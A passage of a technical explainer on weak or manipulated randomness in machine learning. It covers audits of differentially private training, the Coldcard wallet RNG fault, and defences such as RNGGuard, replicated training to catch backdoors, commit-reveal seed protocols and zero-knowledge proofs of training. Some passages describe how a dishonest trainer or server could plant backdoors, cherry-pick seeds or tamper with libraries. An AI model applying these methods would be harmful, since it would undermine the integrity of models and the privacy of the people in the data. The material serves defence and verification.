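Careless shuffling made the leak worse. In one test with a claimed ε of 0.1, shuffling only 1,000 of the 10,000 records at a time raised the measured ε to 0.29. In another test, forming the batches first and then shuffling whole batches raised it to 1.00. Annamalai and colleagues found the second mistake in 290 public code files and correct shuffling in about 10,800, although these files were for ordinary training.

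Opacus is unusual in offering Poisson sampling. According to *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024), there was no known use of Poisson sampling for private training on massive datasets. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) still concentrates on shuffling because practical programs use it.

### Why audits miss a predictable seed

Audits can detect shuffled batches and gaps in the noise, but they generally can't detect a predictable random number generator. Prabhu and colleagues tested this with DeltaSiege, an auditing tool from *Group and Attack* (2023). They ran it on Opacus's Gaussian noise ten times for each of six combinations of ε and δ, and counted the violations it reported.

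| Protection against floating-point attacks | Secure generator | Ordinary generator |
|---|---|---|
| On | 36 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| Off | 59 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The protection against floating-point attacks clearly reduced violations, but the choice of generator made almost no difference. With the protection on, the secure generator had slightly more violations, probably by chance.

An audit misses a weak generator because it looks at the results of many runs together. Suppose it runs the hospital's program 10,000 times, each with a new seed from the clock. The published counts form a bell curve around 112 without the new patient and around 113 with them, and the two curves overlap as much as they should in theory. A real attacker has only one published count but can calculate the exact noise in it by trying seeds. The audit would detect this weakness only if its simulated attacker did the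 same.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks the values inside a program as it runs. The tool records a run on one dataset, then replays it with the same random numbers on a dataset that differs in one record. During the replay, it keeps the outputs of the noise-adding functions fixed, so any later value that changes must depend on private data that has bypassed the noise. The tool also checks whether one record can change the input to a noise function by more than the program assumes, in which case the noise is too small.

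Researchers audited 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus and Diffprivlib, and found 13 privacy violations. In their basic method, they assumed the noise functions were correct. In an extended version, they tested the functions' outputs statistically. Neither method would be likely to detect a seed taken from a clock.

### Separate rules for testing and release

Garfinkel and Leclerc recommend using only cryptographically secure generators to protect real data, and want tutorials on differential privacy to include this advice. Holohan agrees when results will be published, but also wants libraries to accept seeds so that developers can test their code on non-sensitive data. Even a secure generator is unsafe with a 32-bit seed. For repeatable tests, Holohan suggests generating a random 128-bit seed with NumPy and recording it, instead of making one up.

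Israel's Ministry of Health followed much of this advice when it released data on 2014 births. In *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, Hod and Canetti (2025) describe how they designed the release, which has an ε of 9.98 and contains artificial records that resemble the real ones. The program that generated these records originally used the C language's insecure random number generator, and they replaced it with the operating system's secure one.

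They couldn't remove every floating-point weakness. Diffprivlib included Mironov's rounding method, but the method didn't work on the Windows system they had to use. Partly for this reason, the ministry published only the finished table, in which most values are grouped into ranges. It withheld the statistical model behind the table, whose probabilities have many more digits for an attacker to examine.

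## How can the randomness of a training run be protected and checked?

Israel's Ministry of Health replaced its weak generator with a secure one, which stops outsiders from predicting the noise. Different defences are needed if the program calls another generator by mistake, a rented server alters the training, or the trainer tries a thousand seeds and keeps the best.

| Failure | Defence | What can still go wrong |
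|---|---|---|
| A library has a weak generator or seed | Replace it | The program may not call the replacement |
| The program calls the wrong generator | Check which code supplies the numbers | The right generator may get a bad seed |
| A server alters the training | Repeat some of the work elsewhere | Copies with the same bad seed agree |
| The trainer picks a convenient seed | Derive the seed from two parties' values | The trainer may not use that seed |
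| The trainer ignores the agreed seed | Require a proof of training | Proofs are too slow for large models |

### Replacing weak generators

Prabhu and colleagues released RNGGuard in February 2026 to replace weak random number generators without changing a library's source code. They didn't want to wait for each library's developers to fix the problem, or to maintain their own secure copies of the libraries.

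RNGGuard first analyses PyTorch with CodeQL, a tool for searching the structure of source code. It starts from basic random functions, such as torch.randn and torch.randperm, and finds every function that depends on them. It can then check whether each function draws from the right distribution and uses a safe seed.

The rest happens when the training program runs. Python lets a program replace a function in memory, and it loads each library only once. If the developer imports RNGGuard before anything else, all later code uses its replacements. RNGGuard has two modes:

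- The static mode enforces rules. If a call doesn't specify a generator, RNGGuard supplies one seeded from /dev/urandom. For privacy noise, it switches to a cryptographically secure generator.
- The dynamic mode runs statistical tests on the numbers as the program draws them, and warns the developer if they don't fit the expected distribution.

The researchers timed one pass through CIFAR-10 with a small image classifier.

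| Setting | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|
| No RNGGuard | 15 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Rules enforced | 22 seconds | About 64 seconds |
| All numbers tested | 132 seconds | 571 seconds |
| Tests run alongside training | Not given | 374 seconds |
| As above, but only every tenth sequence tested | Not given | 108 seconds |

(Elsewhere the paper puts the slowdown from testing private training at 650%, which would be about 410 seconds instead of 571.)

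Enforcing the rules is clearly worth nine seconds in private training, but the extra seven seconds in ordinary training bring very little benefit. On Linux, PyTorch already takes its default seed from /dev/urandom, and RNGGuard uses the secure generator only for privacy noise. Supplying a new generator for every call that lacks one would also override a seed the developer had fixed on purpose, making the run unrepeatable.

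Prabhu and colleagues argue that securing the basic functions secures everything built on them. In their test, they altered the function for Kaiming initialisation so that it returned uniform values instead of Gaussian ones. RNGGuard detected that the function called the wrong basic function, and the output also failed the statistical test. But the argument applies only to code that uses the replaced Python functions. PyTorch's standard dropout draws its masks in C++, so replacing the functions listed in the paper would not affect it. Compiled models also normally use their own random functions.

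### What 100 samples can reveal

For continuous values, the dynamic mode uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every value x, this test compares the share of samples below x with the share that the correct distribution would put there, and takes the largest gap, D. At RNGGuard's threshold of p < 0.01, n samples raise an alarm if

D > 1.63 / √n

RNGGuard tests 100 samples at a time, so the gap has to exceed about 0.16 to raise an alarm. The subtler bit-level attacks on NumPy's noise produce smaller gaps. The sign attack at β = 4 makes 40% of the values negative instead of 50%, a gap of 0.10, which would raise an alarm in roughly one test in ten. The index attack at γ = 4 makes the noise 6% too weak, a gap of about 0.015, which this test needs about 12,000 samples to detect.

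Numbers from a sound generator also fail the test 1% of the time. A run with 10,000 tests would produce about 100 false alarms, and a developer who sees that many will probably start to ignore them. It would be better to count the alarms, because the sign attack would raise about 1,000 instead of 100. Another option is to pool the samples into fewer, larger tests.

The fastest version of RNGGuard has another weakness if the attacker has tampered with the library. It uses a counter to select every tenth sequence, so an attacker who knew this could leave those alone and alter the rest. Selecting sequences at random would prevent this.

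### A sound generator that the program didn't use

A good random number generator doesn't help if the program gets its numbers from another one. This happened for more than five years in Coldcard, a small device that creates and stores secret Bitcoin keys. On 30 July 2026, users discovered that someone had emptied their wallets. According to ThaiCERT's *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Vulnerability Linked to Bitcoin Theft* (2026), the attackers took about $70.2 million from 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes. A later estimate in Jungco's *Coldcard RNG Flaw Linked to Suspected $88.6M Bitcoin Theft* (2026) covers 4,585 addresses.

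Coldcard's chip contains a hardware random number generator, and Coinkite, the manufacturer, had written sound code to read it. In March 2021 Coinkite moved wallet creation to a new library, which gets its random numbers from a function named rng_get. Block's *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware*, an analysis by engineers at a payments company, explains what went wrong:

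1. Coinkite's hardware code had no function with that name. MicroPython, the version of Python on the device, did have one.
2. MicroPython's function could use either the hardware or a simple software generator, depending on a setting. Coinkite had set it to zero, believing that this would remove both versions. Instead, it selected the software generator.
3. The new library was supposed to stop the build if the hardware generator was missing. But it checked only whether the setting existed, not whether it was on.

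The software generator took its seed from the chip's serial number and some timers. On older models, an attacker who knew the serial number and the earlier calls to the generator had at most about 2^40.7 seeds to try, instead of the intended 2^128. If the clock registers always held the same values at startup, as Block suspects, there were only 80,000.

The device's other safeguards didn't help. A health check looked for the same number twice in a row, which a working software generator rarely produces. Hashing the result made it look uniform but couldn't increase the number of possible seeds. Coinkite reports in its *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) that its reviewers had confirmed that the hardware code was in the finished firmware, but not that wallet creation used it. A few weeks before the theft, Coinkite had one of the best available AI models review the code, and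 it didn't find the fault. Once the theft was public, several developers quickly reproduced the attack with AI models, according to Bitcoin Optech's *Newsletter #416* (2026).

Coinkite's fix is a build check, which now fails the build unless rng_get comes from the hardware code and the software generator is absent. Signing the software, another common safeguard, would not have helped, because a signature shows only that nobody has altered a program since its developers released it, and the version they released already contained the fault.

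A training program can go wrong in the same way. Opacus needs a separate extension for its secure noise, and having it installed doesn't show that the noise function uses it. A developer could test this by temporarily replacing the secure generator with one that returns only zeros. If the noise still varies from run to run, it comes from another source. The same test would have exposed Coldcard's fault, because the device would have kept creating different wallets with its hardware generator disabled. For a compiled model, the developer should test the compiled version, since the compiler may have substituted another generator.

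### Repeating part of the training

A customer who rents a server can't be sure which program it runs, but can ask other servers to repeat some of the work. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing a training run into short sections. One server trains the whole model, and the customer has servers at other companies repeat a few randomly chosen sections from the same starting weights. Honest servers should return similar models, while a server that plants a backdoor should return one that behaves differently.

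The researchers tested this with eight honest servers and eight malicious ones, each with its own backdoor, and identified 99.6% of the malicious servers correctly. The customer's chance of checking the right section depends on how much work they repeat. If a run has T steps and the customer repeats m sections of k steps on n servers, then

chance of catching a change to a single step = m·k / T

extra training steps = m·k·(n − 1)

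Suppose a customer splits a run of 90,000 steps into 45 equal sections and runs nine of them, chosen at random, on three servers instead of one. This adds 36,000 steps, or 40% of the original run. If an attacker tampers with only one section, there is a 20% chance that it is among the nine checked. A backdoor that the attacker has to reinforce throughout training is much easier to catch.

Jia and colleagues let each server use its own seed, so even honest servers return slightly different models. They argue that a backdoor made by reordering clean data would stand out, because its updates don't resemble those from randomly chosen batches. This is plausible, but all eight of their attacks on images used altered data. The method would probably miss an attacker who only picks an unusually bad seed, because the result stays within the range of honest runs. It also assumes that malicious servers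 don't cooperate. If the customer unknowingly sends every server the same tampered library, the servers will all return similarly tampered models.

An exact comparison can detect much smaller differences. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that ByteDance uses to debug the training of its language models. The tool fixes the seeds, the data order and the order of the arithmetic in a suspect run and a reference run, then compares the two. It computes a short fingerprint of the numbers that enter and leave each main operation, and reports the first operation where the fingerprints differ.

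In one run on more than a thousand graphics processors, an alarm went off after about 3,000 steps, and experts failed to find the cause in five days. The tool traced the problem to a timing error that corrupted a few rows of one table. When the two runs first diverged, at step 3,081, their training errors differed by only 0.00001. In eight months, the tool helped diagnose 20 faults in ByteDance's software, and a separate mode found more than 21 cases in which hardware gave wrong results without reporting an error.

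This method could also detect random numbers that a compiler has frozen. If a compiled run and an uncompiled one use the same random functions, a frozen dropout mask would match at the first step and differ at the second. But the method can't detect a bad seed, because both runs must use the same seed. Suppose a trainer tried 10,000 seeds and kept the one that produced the least fair model. Repeating the run with that seed would produce the same unfair model, and every fingerprint would match. The method also misses a tampered generator if both runs use it, but a reference run with a clean, separately installed copy of the library would reveal the tampering at the first altered number.

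*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) adapts exact comparison to a provider that may be dishonest. During training, the provider saves complete checkpoints, including the generator's state, and commits to a record of every step that it can't change later. The auditor chooses which steps to repeat only after the provider has committed. An auditor who picks 10 of 200 steps at random has a 5% chance of selecting an altered step if the provider altered one, and a 41% chance if it altered ten.

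Repeating training steps exactly requires slower, deterministic arithmetic. For a language model with seven billion weights, this and the record-keeping lengthened training by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the text sequences. Xia and colleagues list seven types of attack, including tampering with randomness, but their large simulation tests only the other six. Tampering with randomness is also the hardest type for this method to catch, because the auditor restores the generator's state from the provider's own checkpoint. If the provider chose the seed dishonestly before training began, every repeated step will still be correct.

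### A seed that neither side can choose

The way to stop a trainer from choosing the seed is to make it depend on someone else. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, use the following protocol, in which a trainer and a verifier create the seed together:

1. The two agree on the training method and its settings, and the trainer commits to the dataset. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. It hides its contents from the verifier, but the trainer can't change them later.
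2. The trainer picks a random number a and commits to it.
3. The verifier picks a random number b and sends it to the trainer, with a digital signature that covers both b and the trainer's commitment.
4. The trainer computes the seed s = a ⊕ b and derives all the random numbers for the run from it.

With eight-bit numbers, suppose the trainer commits to a = 178 and the verifier replies with b = 108.

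178 = 10110010

108 = 01101100

s = 11011110 = 222

If b is random, s is equally likely to be any of the 256 values, no matter which a the trainer chose. The same is true if a is random and the verifier can't see it. The seed is therefore random as long as one of the two is honest. Without the commitment, the trainer could wait for b and then pick the a that gives the seed it wants. To get the seed 42, for example, the trainer could claim to have chosen a = 42 ⊕ 108 = 70. With several verifiers, each would have to commit to a number before anyone revealed theirs. Otherwise, the last one to reveal a number could work with the trainer to choose the seed.

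The trainer also has to commit to the data before learning the seed. Otherwise, even if the seed is perfectly random, the trainer could work out the shuffle in advance and rearrange the dataset so that the shuffle puts it into a harmful, non-random order.

This protocol blocks the backdoor in random Fourier features, which requires the attacker to choose the rows of the table G. Under the protocol, a fixed generator produces those rows from a seed that the trainer can't control. After training, the trainer reveals a, and the verifier computes s, regenerates G and compares it with the model's table. The product of an honestly generated row and the attacker's key has a 1 in 500 chance of falling within 0.001 of a required value. The chance that this happens for all 1,200 rows in Collins and colleagues' model is about 1 in 10³²³⁹.

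It also stops a trainer from trying many seeds and reporting the best result, but only if the verifier limits restarts. A trainer who dislikes a result could claim that the run crashed and ask for a new seed. After nine false crash reports, the trainer would have ten results to choose from. The verifier should record every attempt or require the trainer to continue with the original seed after a crash.

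In private training, the trainer can't reveal a at the end, since anyone who also knew b could then remove the noise. A verifier who chose the whole seed could remove it too. Because the trainer must keep the seed secret even from the verifier, Shamsabadi and colleagues combine the protocol with a cryptographic proof.

A public randomness beacon, which publishes a new random value at regular intervals and keeps the old ones available, can take the verifier's place. In drand, for example, several organisations produce each value together, so nobody can predict it unless enough of them collude. The trainer would publish a commitment to the data, the code and a, then use the next beacon value as b. Anyone could then check an ordinary run years later without having taken part. The commitment has to go somewhere public and permanent, so that the trainer can't publish several and keep the one that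 turns out best. Everyone can read the beacon's value, so for privacy noise it is safe only when combined with a secret one.

Xia and colleagues' design uses drand to choose which training steps to repeat, but their main prototype used a local random number generator.

### Proving that the trainer used the seed

A trainer can agree on a seed and then not use it. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation followed agreed rules while keeping its private inputs hidden. In Shamsabadi and colleagues' system, the trainer uses such a proof to show that every batch and all the noise came from the agreed seed, and that the program clipped every gradient correctly. The verifier doesn't learn the seed or the data.

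Such proofs take a lot of computation because the trainer has to turn every multiplication into an equation over whole numbers. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 104 days. Another system, zkDL, can prove the forward and backward passes through a network with ten million weights in tens of seconds, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025). *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) makes proofs of private training much easier to check by folding each step's proof into the next, so the verifier checks only one short proof at the end.

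| System | What the trainer proves | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Each step of ordinary training | About 15 minutes a step |
| zkDL | Forward and backward passes | Tens of seconds for 10 million weights |
| Shamsabadi and colleagues | A whole run of private training, including the seed | About 100 hours on CIFAR-10 |
| Abdolmaleki and colleagues | Each step of private training, including the noise | 2–5 milliseconds to check a proof of 3–4 kilobytes; proving time grows with the number of examples |
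| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on chosen texts | 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights |

The 100-hour run produced a model with 91% accuracy and a certified ε of 0.55. However, Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge that their program, which shuffles the data and cuts it into batches, doesn't fully match the way they calculate ε. The proof therefore shows that the trainer followed the program, but not that the program is as private as calculated. Audits of shuffled training have found that the difference between actual and calculated privacy can be large.

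Liang and colleagues' method proves only how well the finished model performs, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. This prevents a trainer from picking the seed that happened to do best on a known test. But it doesn't check where the random numbers came from, so a model with a backdoor in its random features could pass.

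There may be ways to prove that training was private with less computation. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025), the trainer divides training into a few phases and proves only that each one ended with a gradient close to zero, instead of proving every step.

Simple statistics are far easier to verify than training. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, address the problem that a dishonest publisher can blame false figures on privacy noise. A hospital could hide an outbreak by publishing 80 cases instead of 112 and attributing the difference to noise, which it has good reason not to reveal. In their protocol, the publisher commits to a list of secret random bits, and public coin flips then determine which of them to reverse. The sum of the resulting bits is the noise, so the publisher can't choose it and outsiders can't calculate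 it. A proof shows that the published count includes the noise correctly. They consider the method practical, but it covers counts, not model training.

### What the standards leave out

NIST's SP 800-90 series of standards for secure random numbers has three parts. SP 800-90A specifies generators based on hash functions and block ciphers. SP 800-90B covers physical sources of entropy and requires them to include continuous tests, such as one that detects a value repeating too often. SP 800-90C explains how to combine a source and a generator into a complete system. The series is much more useful for security than the statistical tests in SP 800-22, because it covers the seed and the design of the generator as well as its output.

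All three deal with random bits, but many of the failures in machine learning happen after a generator has produced good ones. A library can convert the bits into noise with the wrong distribution, a compiler can turn them into constants, and a trainer can discard a seed they don't like. Even if Coldcard's hardware generator had met every requirement in the series, that would not have protected its wallets.

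Prabhu and colleagues' survey found that most of the libraries' own tests check only basic properties, such as whether the same seed gives the same numbers. TensorFlow has statistical tests for two of its distributions, but only when a developer uses it through Keras. Of the libraries surveyed, only JAX Privacy tests whether its Gaussian noise follows a bell curve.

Prabhu and colleagues, like Dahiya and colleagues before them, want randomness standards written for machine learning. They argue that cryptographic standards don't cover the distributions that training needs and that cryptographic generators are too slow to use everywhere. The argument about speed is stronger for ordinary training, where secrecy rarely matters, than for privacy noise, where their own measurements show only a modest delay.

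A useful standard would set different requirements for different uses. Dropout needs the right distribution and a new mask at every step, so a fast generator with a published seed is good enough. Privacy noise needs a secure generator, a secret seed of at least 128 bits and a new seed whenever someone restores the machine from a snapshot. An outsourced run needs a seed that the provider couldn't choose. For each use, the standard would also have to require a test of the finished program, because the program might not use the generator even if the generator itself passes.
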